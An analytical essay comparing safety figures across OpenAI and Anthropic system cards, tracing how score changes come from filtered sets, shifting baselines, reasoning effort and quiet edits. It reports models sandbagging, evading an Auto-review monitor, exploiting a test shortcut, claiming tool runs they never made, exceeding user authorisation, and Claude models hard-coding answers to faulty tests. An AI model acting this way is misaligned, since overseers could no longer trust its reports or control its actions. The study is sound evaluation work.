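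In the October addendum, the October version of GPT-5 Instant scored between 0.957 and 0.981 on StrongReject across four types of harm. In November, the same version received a single overall score of 0.850, lower than any of the four. The August version's scores fell further, from between 0.926 and 0.967 to 0.683. OpenAI described the test in almost the same words both times.

A likely explanation appears in the GPT-5.2 update, where OpenAI calls the test "StrongReject filtered". OpenAI explains that it removed the prompts on which all its models were consistently safe, because the original set was saturated. Removing these prompts shrinks the total without changing the number of failures, so it should multiply every model's failure rate by about the same factor. If the four October scores are averaged equally, the October version's failure rate rose from 3.1% to 15.0%, a factor of 4.8,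 and the August version's rose from 5.3% to 31.7%, a factor of 6.0. GPT-5 Thinking's rose by a factor of nearly nine, though from only 0.3%. These factors differ too much for filtering to explain the whole change, but it could explain most of it.

If so, OpenAI had already filtered the set by 12 November and told readers a month later. GPT-5.1 Instant's score supports this, because it was 0.976 both in November, under the plain name, and in December, under the "filtered" one. Filtering the set between those dates would have made the model's 2.4% failure rate several times larger. Alternatively, OpenAI may have placed old, unfiltered scores next to new, filtered ones in December. That would exaggerate the apparent fall from GPT-5.1 Instant's 0.976 to GPT-5.2 Instant's 0.878, which OpenAI attributes partly to faults in the grader and partly to real regressions on illicit requests. The sharp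 drop between October and November makes this second explanation less likely.

A week later, the GPT-5.2-Codex addendum again called the test just "StrongReject" and didn't mention filtering. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 0.967, the same as in November, and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.933. A reader can compare those two scores with each other, but can't be sure that either is comparable with GPT-5.2 Thinking's 0.975.

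#### The Codex models

The November and December documents list the same scores for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in ten of the twelve content categories they share. The other two are the tests from October. The mental health score rose from 0.519 to 0.597, and the emotional reliance score fell from 0.917 to 0.826.

The second change reverses a comparison. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.911 on emotional reliance, which is 0.085 better than the baseline in its own addendum but 0.006 worse than the score OpenAI had published for that baseline a month earlier. The re-run baseline is the fairer comparison if OpenAI tested both models under the same conditions in December. But OpenAI doesn't mention that the baseline's score changed, so only a reader who opened the earlier card would notice. OpenAI was more open about this in its card for the next model, GPT-5.3-Codex, where it says its content tests and categories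 are continually improving and uses "the latest GPT-5.2-Thinking" as the baseline.

OpenAI handled a change to its Cyber Range test much better. In this test, the model has to carry out a complete attack on a simulated network, and it passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. The GPT-5.2 update lists nine scenarios, of which Codex-Max passed seven and GPT-5.2 passed six. The GPT-5.2-Codex addendum lists eleven, of which Codex-Max passed nine and GPT-5.2 passed seven. Codex-Max's pass rate rose from 77.8% to 81.8% and GPT-5.2's fell from 66.7% to 63.6%, although neither model's result changed on any of the nine original scenarios. OpenAI names the two new scenarios and lists a pass or fail for every scenario, so a reader can exclude the new ones and recover the old totals.

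The most complete series of scores in the addenda comes from a test of whether a coding model avoids deleting or overwriting a user's work. The November card lists 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex, 0.70 for GPT-5.1-Codex and 0.75 for Codex-Max. In December, OpenAI repeated all three scores unchanged and added 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex. It does not list four generations together for any content category.

### Following harassment and hate to GPT-5.2

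Harassment is a reasonable category to follow from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, because a score exists at every step for the Instant models.

| Model | October document | November document | December document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, 15 August | 0.653 | 0.683 | – |
| GPT-5 Instant, 3 October | 0.706 | 0.745 | – |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | – | 0.836 | 0.836 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | – | – | 0.770 |

Someone who took the first score from October and the last from December would find a gain of 0.117. The scores in between split it into four steps:

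0.770 − 0.653 = 0.030 + 0.062 + 0.091 − 0.066 = 0.117

The August version's own score changed by 0.030 between the two addenda, so that difference comes from a change in the test. OpenAI renamed the category from "harassment/threatening" to "harassment" at the same time. The October update added 0.062 and GPT-5.1 another 0.091, but GPT-5.2 lost 0.066, so the real gain over the August version is about 0.087 if the test stayed the same from November to December. GPT-5.1 Instant's identical score doesn't prove the test was unchanged, because OpenAI may have copied the number.

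Scores for hate can be compared only from November onward. In October there were two categories, "non-violent hate" and "hate/threatening", on which the August version scored 0.800 and 0.780. In November there was only "hate", and the same version scored 0.74. Merely pooling the old prompts would have given a score between 0.780 and 0.800, so OpenAI must also have changed the prompts or the grading, unless the model happened to do worse on a second run. From November the series is 0.74, 0.806, 0.897 and then 0.802 for GPT-5.2 Instant, which is almost the same as the score for the October version of GPT-5 Instant. The December document doesn't show this because its table has no GPT-5 model.

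The drops in score from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 Instant, 0.066 on harassment and 0.095 on hate, are probably real, although OpenAI gives neither the number of prompts nor a significance test. The best available measure of noise is the change in GPT-5.1 Thinking's scores between documents. Apart from the small personal-data set, those scores changed by at most 0.034, and both drops are well outside that range. In the same release, GPT-5.2 Thinking's scores rose from 0.749 to 0.859 on harassment and from 0.824 to 0.923 on hate, so a claim that "GPT-5.2" improved or declined on hateful content would be wrong for one of the two models.

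OpenAI writes in its summary that the GPT-5.2 models "generally perform on par with or better than" their predecessors. This is true of Thinking, which improved in ten of eleven categories and tied in the other. Instant improved in five, fell in five and tied in one. OpenAI also writes that the models especially improved on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, but Instant's score on emotional reliance fell from 0.945 to 0.938. The summary doesn't mention Instant's larger falls on harassment and hate.

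Other categories were merged or dropped in the GPT-5.2 update. November's two self-harm rows became one in December. GPT-5.1 Instant's December score of 0.925 lies between its two November scores, as it should if OpenAI pooled the rows, but GPT-5.1 Thinking's 0.937 is below both of its November scores, so some answers or grades must also have changed. The update has no row for violent illicit requests. The Codex-Max card shows that "illicit" is the new name for the non-violent row, because it lists "illicit" and "illicit/violent" side by side, with the same scores that GPT-5.1 Thinking had for non-violent and violent requests in the addendum six days earlier. The missing row is unfortunate because OpenAI found part of GPT-5.2 Instant's weakness to jailbreaks in illicit requests.

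### Results that appeared one document late

Some results missing from a short addendum are published only later, as a baseline for the next model. In the GPT-5.2 update, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.1 Instant resisted only 57.5% of attacks in a test that hides instructions in simulated email connections, while GPT-5.2 Instant resisted 99.7%. OpenAI drew this test from the same data it used in training, so the high score doesn't show resistance to unfamiliar attacks. The 57.5% is more informative, but the GPT-5.1 addendum omitted it, so someone choosing that model in November would not have found it there.

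Similarly, the GPT-5.1 addendum has no score for how well the model follows OpenAI's policy on cybersecurity requests. Compliance in cases based on production traffic fell from 90.0% for GPT-5 Thinking to 86.6% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, but this decline only became public in the December table, which also reports 96.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

OpenAI's tests for deception follow the same pattern. OpenAI counts an answer as deceptive when the model misrepresents its own reasoning or actions, such as by claiming to have run a tool it never ran. In the sample of production traffic, it found deception in 7.7% of GPT-5.1 Thinking's answers and 1.6% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's. The November addendum has no deception section, although the August card reported several such tests. OpenAI may not have run them on GPT-5.1 before its launch, and nothing in the documents suggests that it held back results.

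One of these tests shows how much a reader can recover across a gap. OpenAI removes the images from questions about charts and measures how often the model answers anyway. In August GPT-5 Thinking did so 9% of the time, against 87% for o3. By December OpenAI had split the test by how strictly the prompt limits the form of the answer:

| Missing-image test (lower is better) | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
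|---|---|---|
| Strict output requirements | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient output requirements | 34.1% | 54% |

GPT-5.1 Thinking's two rates are nearly equal, so its overall rate must be about 34%, however many prompts each half has. GPT-5.2 Thinking's must be between 54% and 89%. If OpenAI kept the same questions and grader, the model got worse at this in two successive releases. OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.2 Thinking puts strict instructions, such as "Only output an integer", ahead of admitting that it can't see the image. This accounts for the gap between the two halves, but not for the rise from 34.1% to 54% on the lenient half.

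In August, OpenAI noted that gpt-5-main had become worse at handling conflicting instructions and promised a fix. None of the four later documents reports the test again, so they don't show whether OpenAI fixed the problem.

### Two versions of the GPT-5.2 update

The scores above come mostly from PDF files, but OpenAI also publishes the documents as web pages on its Deployment Safety site. The web version of the October addendum has the same disallowed-content, jailbreak and SimpleQA scores as the PDF. The web version of the GPT-5.1 addendum has no added sections.

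OpenAI still dates the web version of the GPT-5.2 update 11 December 2025, but the page contains a section marked "This section was added on April 24, 2026." It covers the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that it produces before answering. OpenAI tested whether a second model could detect unsafe behaviour by reading this reasoning. GPT-5.2 Thinking was somewhat harder to monitor overall than GPT-5 Thinking, and substantially harder in two groups of tests. One group involved sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance, and the cases that the monitor missed there appeared genuine when OpenAI inspected them. The other concerned the model's use of remembered information, and OpenAI suspects that much of the decline there comes from the way it graded the answers.

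OpenAI published this unfavourable result more than four months after launch, in a marked, dated section that a reader of the PDF would miss. The addition also renumbered everything after it. "Figure 5" is a chart of virology questions in the PDF and a chart of monitorability on the web, so a citation by figure number leads to different evidence depending on the copy. The web version also has a new sentence in the cybersecurity section that points to a case study by Irregular, an outside security company that had tested the model. OpenAI did not date that change, and a reader would find it only by comparing the two versions line by line.

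## GPT-5.6 and GPT-6: one name for several models, and variants without their own card

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI released new ChatGPT models named GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, while the July models with the same names remained in use in Codex and ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes the two pairs only by month. By contrast, when OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant in October 2025, the new version replaced the old one.

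The August Sol has two possible predecessors. By name it follows the July Sol, but in ChatGPT it took over from GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI did not pick one of them for the whole document, and its tables set the August Sol beside different earlier models:

| Test | Earlier models in the table |
|---|---|
| Disallowed content | GPT-5.3 Instant; GPT-5.5 Instant at launch and after its May and June updates |
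| HealthBench | GPT-5.3 Instant; GPT-5.5 Instant |
| Cyber range | GPT-5.3 Codex; GPT-5.4 Thinking; GPT-5.5 Thinking |
| Refusals on biology | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 Thinking; GPT-5.6 Sol (July) |

The biology table has scores for both the July and August versions of Sol. The August version scored 0.954 on the most severe requests and 0.945 on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, compared with 0.943 and 0.911 for the July version. The other three tables have no July scores, so a company that uses Sol in both ChatGPT and Codex can't tell from them whether the two models differ.

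For some risks OpenAI relied on the July results. It did not test the August Sol for AI self-improvement because its capabilities were similar to the July version's. It also skipped one of three biology tests for Critical, the framework's level above High, because Sol had scored below the threshold on the other two and OpenAI's majority rule meant the third could not change the outcome. The cybersecurity results come from near-final checkpoints, though OpenAI says it did no new training to advance cyber skills between those checkpoints and the launch models. The heading "GPT-5.6 Sol (August)" therefore covers slightly different weights in the cyber-range table and the content table.

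### Three versions of the predecessor

OpenAI had updated GPT-5.5 Instant twice since launching it in May, and lists all three versions beside the August Sol. The result of the comparison depends heavily on which version a reader picks.

| Production Benchmarks (higher is better) | GPT-5.5 Instant, launch | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.913 | 0.959 | 0.967 | 0.959 |
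| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 0.957 | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.997 |
| Extremism | 0.925 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.906 |
| Hate | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.982 |
| Self-harm | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.934 |
| Gore | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 | 0.765 |
| Sexual content | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.914 |
| Sexual content, minors | 0.829 | 0.991 | 0.939 | 0.922 |

Sol scores higher than the launch version in six of the eight categories but lower than the June update in six. OpenAI compared Sol with the June update, which is the right comparison for describing what changed for ChatGPT users on 6 August. Of the six falls, it found only those on gore and sexual content statistically significant, and many of the others are tiny. The extremism set must contain at least 53 prompts to produce all the reported scores. If it contains exactly 53, Sol failed five and the June update failed three.

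OpenAI's prose is less clear than its table about whether an exception is a decline or an improvement. OpenAI describes Sol as comparable to the June update except on gore and sexual content, and Luna as comparable "with the exception of gore". On gore, Sol declined, while Luna improved from 0.827 to 0.865.

The May and June updates have no known separate cards. The August document links the June update to ChatGPT's release notes of 24 June, and that update's safety scores seem to have become public only as a baseline for the next model. The labels are also easy to misread, since "GPT-5.5 Instant (May Update)" is not the model that OpenAI launched in May.

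### The line of ChatGPT's default models

The name of the fast model that most ChatGPT users talk to changed at least five times between August 2025 and August 2026, and OpenAI has documented the model in cards, addenda, updates and an appendix.

| Document date | Model | Form of the document | Main baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | gpt-5-main, later "GPT-5 Instant" | system card | GPT-4o |
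| 27 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant of 3 October | addendum to the GPT-5 card | GPT-5 Instant of 15 August |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant | addendum to the GPT-5 card | both versions of GPT-5 Instant |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant | update to the GPT-5 card | GPT-5.1 Instant |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | system card | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 Instant |
| 4 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | system card | GPT-5.3 Instant |
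| 6 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna (August) | "August Updates" | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update |
| 22 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna |

The version numbers skip, and OpenAI explained in the May card that no GPT-5.4 Instant exists. It also relabelled the larger GPT-5.5 as "GPT-5.5 Thinking" to avoid confusion with the Instant model. In August, Sol became the default for Plus and Pro users, while users of the free and cheaper Go plans got another new default, apparently Luna. The September row is based only on the model names, because OpenAI introduces GPT-6 Sol and Luna in that appendix without stating which product uses them by default.

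A tier name can also change its place in the range. When OpenAI launched the GPT-5.6 family in July, Sol was the "new flagship model". By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described GPT-6 Sol as a cheaper alternative to Astra. GPT-6 Sol scored 66.3% on SEC-Bench Pro, a test of finding security flaws in browser engines. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 79.1%, but used more tokens (the units of text that a model produces).

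OpenAI has since published at least two more documents in this line, which its Deployment Safety front page lists as "GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna: October 2026 update" and "Addendum to GPT-6 Luna System Card: October 29, 2026 Update". The month was enough to distinguish two versions of GPT-5.6 Luna, but it may not be enough for GPT-6 Luna, which has two October documents. The second title refers to a "GPT-6 Luna System Card", but OpenAI first published GPT-6 Luna's results in an appendix to the card for Astra. Readers may need to know this to find them.

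### OpenAI's warning about earlier cards

OpenAI warns above the content table in the August document that policies, graders, datasets and other details of measurement change over time. It says that scores from earlier cards that are missing from the table "should generally not be considered directly comparable to these most recent results". The older note on "latest versions" did not mention changes to the test itself.

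In the May card, OpenAI put only the older note above the same table, so it must have introduced the stronger warning between 4 May and 6 August 2026, possibly in the GPT-5.6 preview card of 26 June or the full card of 9 July. It repeated the warning in the Astra card in September.

Two models appear in both the May and August tables, and their scores show that the warning was justified. The changes below are the August score minus the May score, and the GPT-5.5 Instant column uses the launch version.

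| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | −0.024 | −0.021 |
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | +0.007 | 0.000 |
| Extremism | −0.057 | −0.018 |
| Hate | +0.096 | +0.173 |
| Self-harm | −0.038 | −0.034 |
| Gore | −0.055 | −0.099 |
| Sexual content | +0.031 | +0.030 |
| Sexual content, minors | +0.027 | +0.019 |

The two models' scores did not move in opposite directions in any category, and in three categories the changes are within 0.004 of each other. Updates to two separate models would be unlikely to produce this pattern, so OpenAI must have changed the prompts or the grading. Scores on the image tests changed even more. GPT-5.3 Instant's score on self-harm images fell from 0.993 to 0.871 and GPT-5.5 Instant's from 0.982 to 0.868, though OpenAI describes the test in the same words both times.

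Re-running an older model alongside the new one avoids most of this problem. On sexual content, GPT-5.5 Instant trailed GPT-5.3 Instant by 0.051 in May and by 0.052 in August, although both models' scores rose in between. But OpenAI chooses which older models to re-run, and the oldest in the August content table is GPT-5.3 Instant. A reader who wants to know whether ChatGPT is safer than it was under GPT-5 Instant has no pair of scores that OpenAI would call comparable, and would have to add up the gaps between successive models.

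Other changes affect the comparison without altering a test's name. For virology troubleshooting, OpenAI compared models in May with the median expert's score of 22.1%. In August it used a threshold of 31%, close to the 80th percentile of experts, so the expert threshold became harder to pass. In the Astra card, it replaced not_unsafe with a "safe completion rate" that covers the model's actions as well as its answers. OpenAI also ran the tests for users under 18 with age-specific protections switched on, a condition it does not mention for the same tests in August.

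### Reasoning effort

OpenAI's recent models have a setting called reasoning effort, which controls how much computation they use to think before they answer. OpenAI ran the August safety tests at the lowest effort and the capability tests at the highest. A capability test at low effort could miss a dangerous skill that a determined user would bring out by raising the setting, while safety tests of content at maximum effort would describe a mode that few people use.

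The choice affects how a model is classified. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 Instant in the High category for cybersecurity based on tests at "xhigh" effort, although ChatGPT runs that model at low effort.

With GPT-5.6, Plus and Pro users also got a slider that sets how much effort ChatGPT puts into an answer. The published content scores cover only the lowest setting. More reasoning might make Sol better at recognising a harmful request, or it might make a harmful answer more useful, and the August content table can't show which.

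The effort setting can matter more than a new generation of model. The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.1 Terra*, a Russian news report, gives OpenAI's figures from a test made of prompts that provoke factual errors. At low effort, the error rate was 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 16.7% for GPT-6.1 Terra. At maximum effort, GPT-6.1 Terra's rate was 4.3%, 18 points lower than GPT-5.6 Terra's, which must have been about 22%.

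| Setting of GPT-5.6 Terra | Setting of GPT-6.1 Terra | Apparent fall in errors |
|---|---|---|
| low | low | 37 points |
| maximum | maximum | 18 points |
| maximum | low | about 6 points |
| low | maximum | about 49 points |

A reader who took one figure from each of two cards without checking the settings could arrive at any of the four results.

OpenAI does not keep the split between safety and capability tests in every later document. In the Astra card, it reports its main alignment results, such as how often a model tries to get round a restriction, at maximum effort. The change makes sense because those tests involve long agentic tasks, where users are more likely to choose high effort. But readers cannot tell from the August rule which setting OpenAI used in September.

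The same label, such as "maximum", can cover different amounts of computation. On ExploitGym, a test of writing working exploits for known software flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol's best result was 30.3% and GPT-6 Sol's was 22.1%. But GPT-5.6 Sol used substantially more tokens, and GPT-6 Sol scored higher at comparable token counts. OpenAI reports this comparison as well as the best results, which is more useful than a single score at "maximum".

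### The length adjustment on HealthBench

A test's metric can change without breaking the comparison if the developer prints the old and new figures together. OpenAI does this for HealthBench, where it adjusts scores for the length of the answers. On HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians, the formula is:

adjusted score = unadjusted score − 1.47 × (mean length − 2,000) / 500

GPT-5.5 Instant scored 40.7 with answers averaging 2,775 characters. The penalty is 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, so the extra 775 characters lower the score by 2.28 points, to 38.4. OpenAI reports this as "38.4 (40.7, 2,775)", so a reader who distrusts the penalty can use the raw score or apply a different penalty.

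Printing both figures is most useful when they disagree:

| HealthBench Professional | Unadjusted | Mean length (characters) | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 40.7 | 2,775 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 56.6 | 2,894 | 54.0 |
| "GPT-5.6 Sol" in the Astra card | 64.1 | 3,228 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 59.5 | 1,573 | 60.8 |

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 0.3 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol after an adjustment for answer length, and 4.6 points lower before it. GPT-6 Sol's answers are about half as long, so the formula adds 1.3 points to its score and subtracts 3.6 from GPT-5.6 Sol's. Whether GPT-6 Sol is better for clinicians depends on how much they value short answers, and the table at least lets them see this tradeoff.

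The formula is also less reliable for very short answers. On the original HealthBench, GPT-6 Sol's answers average 977 characters, and the adjustment raises its score from 47.1 to 53.2. OpenAI says answers this short fall below the range it used to calibrate the penalty, so the 6.1-point increase is an extrapolation.

HealthBench scores were also more consistent between cards than the content scores. GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant have identical scores and answer lengths in the May and August documents, so OpenAI probably copied them. If so, the health baseline in August is GPT-5.5 Instant as launched, whereas the content baseline is the June update. OpenAI reports that Sol gained 15.6 points on HealthBench Professional, but some of that gain may have reached ChatGPT users earlier, with the May or June update. Comparisons with cards from before May are weaker, because OpenAI switched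 to an updated implementation of HealthBench that month and recomputed its older scores.

### The GPT-6 documents of autumn 2026

OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September and had added six entries to its change log by the end of the month. On 9 September it clarified what its alignment tests can show about new situations and removed a plot "to reduce confusion". On 22 September it corrected Astra's HealthBench scores, noted that it had updated some alignment tests, and added the appendix on GPT-6 Sol and Luna. On 29 September it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

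The log is a clear improvement on the web version of the GPT-5.2 update, where OpenAI left one of its changes undated. OpenAI explains that a misconfigured test made Astra's HealthBench scores wrong, but neither the log entry nor the note above the table gives the old scores. Anyone who quoted the 3 September figure needs an old copy to find out how far off it was.

OpenAI treated its alignment tests more carefully. It left the original results in the main text and put results from the updated tests in the appendix, with GPT-5.6 Sol in both. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round Auto-review, a second model that blocks unsafe commands in Codex, in 5% of runs on the old version and 7.3% on the new one. The model's name and the reasoning effort are the same, so the difference probably comes from the change to the test or from chance. Readers can allow for it when comparing other models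 across the two versions.

The overlap is less helpful where OpenAI also changed its description of the result. In one test, the infrastructure around a very hard hacking problem contains a tempting shortcut. The main text says GPT-5.6 Sol "mounted a substantial attack" on the shortcut 55.4% of the time. The appendix says the model tried to exploit it in 59.6% of cases and succeeded in 53.0%. The 55.4% might correspond to either appendix figure or to something in between.

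#### Which GPT-5.6 Sol is the baseline

In the Astra card, OpenAI dropped the month labels and called the baseline "GPT-5.6 Sol". This baseline scored 0.943 and 0.911 on the biology refusal test, the same as the July model in the August document, while the August model scored 0.954 and 0.945. So at least on this test, GPT-6 Sol's baseline is the July model that people were using in Codex, and probably not the one that ChatGPT users had.

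The choice of GPT-5.6 Sol as a baseline could make a large difference. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-6 Sol scores 0.3 points higher than the unlabelled GPT-5.6 Sol and 6.8 points higher than the August model. Some of the gap between the two older scores may come from reasoning effort, since OpenAI tested the August model's safety at the lowest setting. The published figures don't separate the effect of the model from that of the setting.

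Some baselines in the card are low because of how OpenAI built the tests. On a fixed set of jailbreaks about high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8% of attacks and GPT-6 Sol resisted 85.8%. OpenAI generated the attacks to defeat earlier GPT models, so it expected those models to do badly. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes the new models' scores better evidence of general robustness. But the 5.8% score is weak evidence of how GPT-5.6 Sol handled attacks in ordinary use.

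#### Following safeguards instead of names

Readers of the appendix on GPT-6 Sol and Luna need to consult two cards. The appendix gives the results, and the main text about Astra describes the tests. The safeguards are described in the GPT-5.6 card from July. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Sol and Luna High for cybersecurity, the same rating as their predecessors, and rates Astra Critical.

GPT-6.1 Terra followed on 26 October as an addendum to the Astra card, although its name would lead a reader to look elsewhere. The Geek reports that Terra stayed on GPT-5.6 when Sol and Luna moved to GPT-6 in September, so 6.1 is the first version of Terra in the new generation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* presents it as a step up from GPT-5.6 Terra. InfoCity's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.1 Terra* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the new Terra Critical in cybersecurity and gave it the same strict safeguards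 as Astra, which is probably why OpenAI added it to the Astra card.

Grouping documents by safeguards avoids repetition and tells customers which protections apply, but it makes comparison over time harder. The earlier Terra's main results are in a different card, though the Astra card includes a few of its results. In a test of office tasks with many opportunities for mistakes, GPT-5.6 Terra caused an unintended outcome 13.5% of the time without OpenAI's policy on asking users for confirmation, and 5.7% with it. These are natural baselines for GPT-6.1 Terra if OpenAI did not change the test between September and October. InfoCity also reports that developers access the new model as gpt-6.1-terra, which has no date and so does not by itself identify a dated version.

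### Pro variants

OpenAI also sells "Pro" versions of its reasoning models, though "Pro" is also the name of a ChatGPT subscription. The GPT-5 card describes gpt-5-thinking-pro as gpt-5-thinking using parallel computation when it answers. It appears to produce several lines of reasoning and select or combine the best. OpenAI considered the safety results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies" for the Pro version and did not repeat those tests. It did test the Pro version on biology, because parallel computation could raise the scores and gpt-5-thinking was already near the High threshold. For the earlier o3-pro, it had referred readers to the o3 card.

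The argument for using the base model's results as a proxy for Pro's is that both have the same weights. Anyone with access to the base model can roughly imitate Pro by asking the same question many times and having a model choose the best answer. If the base model is safe even when a user does that, building the method into Pro should add little risk.

The argument against this proxy is that the danger comes from the whole system, including whatever OpenAI builds around the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves a hard task in 30% of independent attempts. A Pro setting that makes eight attempts and always recognises a correct one would solve it 94% of the time. A model that gives an unsafe answer 5% of the time would give at least one across eight attempts 34% of the time, though the user would see it only if the selection step picked it. Real attempts are not independent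 and selection is imperfect, so these are upper limits. The proxy works best for tests that already allow many attempts, such as the cyber range, which allows 16 per scenario.

#### The criticism of GPT-5.4 Pro

On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro together, with a card that covered only Thinking. Outside researchers objected that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several risky kinds of work, including biological research, and had no public safety tests. They had noticed the gap after mistakenly running a set of biology questions on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. Pro scored markedly higher, and they found no published safety results to check its scores against.

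They worried that outsiders would underestimate what the best available system could do. They did not claim that GPT-5.4 Pro was likely to cause a catastrophe, mainly because OpenAI's other safeguards, such as its filters for dangerous biology, would still apply. They proposed that a team of one to three people at an existing organisation should test such models quickly after release.

Other researchers replied that the practice went back at least to o3-pro and that OpenAI had explained it in the GPT-5 card. The critics corrected their account, adding that Pro models were probably the Thinking models with extra machinery around them, but kept their recommendations. The correction weakens the charge that OpenAI had released an untested model, but it does not establish how much the machinery adds, which the GPT-5 card had treated as worth measuring for biology. OpenAI does not appear to have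 answered the March criticism publicly.

OpenAI was more explicit about the Pro version in the GPT-5.5 card, published on 23 April 2026, than it had been in March. According to the blog 4o4-ai, it again used the phrase "strong proxies", this time for GPT-5.5 Pro, and said that it tests the Pro version separately "in certain cases". According to a line from OpenAI's website saved by ConductAtlas, the company updated the card a day later with safeguards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro in the API, the service through which developers use its models. Pro still had no card of its own, but the base model's card now covered it by name. A reader comparing GPT-5.4 Pro with GPT-5.5 Pro has no published safety baseline for the older model.

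In September, OpenAI went further with dots, which run on the same Astra model but with a different harness (the software that connects a model to its tools and instructions) and a time budget that lets them work for much longer. OpenAI repeated several of Astra's alignment tests under these conditions and published the results in the dots appendix. Astra's earlier results were a good guide to most of the new ones. Astra ignored warnings in 17.4% of runs at its maximum reasoning budget and in 15.0% to 17.2% across the time budgets. When its search tool was missing, it did not admit this in 1.6% of cases at the maximum reasoning budget and in 2.5% to 3.3% across the time budgets.

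A new test, in which a dot has to keep track of changing permissions across a chain of related tasks, gave a less reassuring result. OpenAI flagged 8.6% of runs for going beyond what the user had authorised when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and 19.7% when there were ten. All the violations were of moderate severity, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. The tests in the main part of the Astra card do not include such chains.

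## Anthropic's Claude 4 card, its addendum and its dated corrections

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May, gave a wrong score for Opus 4. The *System Card Addendum* (2025), released with Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August, gave the correct score, but Anthropic did not correct the card itself until 2 September. During those four weeks, anyone comparing Opus 4 with Opus 4.1 could reach very different conclusions depending on which document they read.

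### The wrong score

The score comes from an evaluation called Claude Code Impossible Tasks. Anthropic gave the models programming tasks that it had secretly made unsolvable, for example by putting a bug in one of the tests that the code had to pass. A model that cheats writes code that recognises the faulty test and returns the answer needed to pass it. In one task, the model had to write a function that calculates integrals, and the faulty test required 0.152621 for an integral whose true value is about 0.843. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the previous model, added a special case for that input even when the instructions forbade it. Opus 4 also added one when given minimal instructions, but reported the bug when told not to cheat.

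Anthropic ran the tasks once with minimal instructions and once with an "anti-hack prompt", which asks for a general solution and tells the model to report faulty tests. The second run measures how well a model follows those instructions.

| Share of tasks on which the model cheated (lower is better) | Card as published in May | Corrected figures |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, minimal instructions | 47% | 51% |
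| Opus 4, anti-hack prompt | 5% | 19% |
| Sonnet 4, minimal instructions | 45% | 51% |
| Sonnet 4, anti-hack prompt | 10% | 7% |
| Sonnet 3.7, minimal instructions | 78% | 78% |
| Sonnet 3.7, anti-hack prompt | 80% | 80% |
| Opus 4.1, minimal instructions | – | 52% (addendum only) |
| Opus 4.1, anti-hack prompt | – | 18% (addendum only) |

In a footnote to the August table, Anthropic attributes the changes in the scores with minimal instructions to a larger sample. It admits an "error" in Opus 4's anti-hack score but doesn't describe it. It also lists Sonnet 4's change from 10% to 7% as a correction, without making clear whether the same error or the larger sample caused it.

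Because of the error, Anthropic wrote in the May card that Opus 4 did best with the anti-hack prompt and might be easier to steer than Sonnet 4. In the corrected figures, Opus 4 cheats almost three times as often as Sonnet 4 under that prompt.

### Comparing Opus 4 with Opus 4.1 in mid-August

A reader who took Opus 4's score from the card and Opus 4.1's from the addendum would have seen cheating under the anti-hack prompt rise from 5% to 18%, as if the update had made the model much worse at following a plain instruction. The addendum gives scores for both models, 19% for Opus 4 and 18% for Opus 4.1, which is no real change.

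The wrong score also affected the comparison of averages. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 had the same average rate of cheating across its six reward-hacking measures, and the scores in the August table do average 18% for both models. With the May scores, Opus 4's average would be 15%, and Opus 4.1 would look worse.

The models had equal averages, but their results differed between tests. On coding problems chosen because they tempt models to cheat, the cheating rate rose from 9% to 12%, while in one of the training environments it fell from 15% to 10%. Anthropic thought Opus 4.1 might be somewhat more likely to cheat in real use.

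Readers who started from the addendum could see the warning in the footnote, but those who started from the card had no warning until September. The card is the longer document, and the addendum refers to it for methods.

On another test, mixing the two documents would have hidden an improvement. Both report how often the models respond harmlessly to single requests that break Anthropic's usage policy. Opus 4 scored 98.43% in May, and Opus 4.1 scored 98.76% in August, a gain of 0.33 points that is about the size of the margins of error. But Anthropic also re-ran Opus 4 in August, and it scored 97.27%:

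98.76 − 98.43 = (97.27 − 98.43) + (98.76 − 97.27) = −1.16 + 1.49 = 0.33

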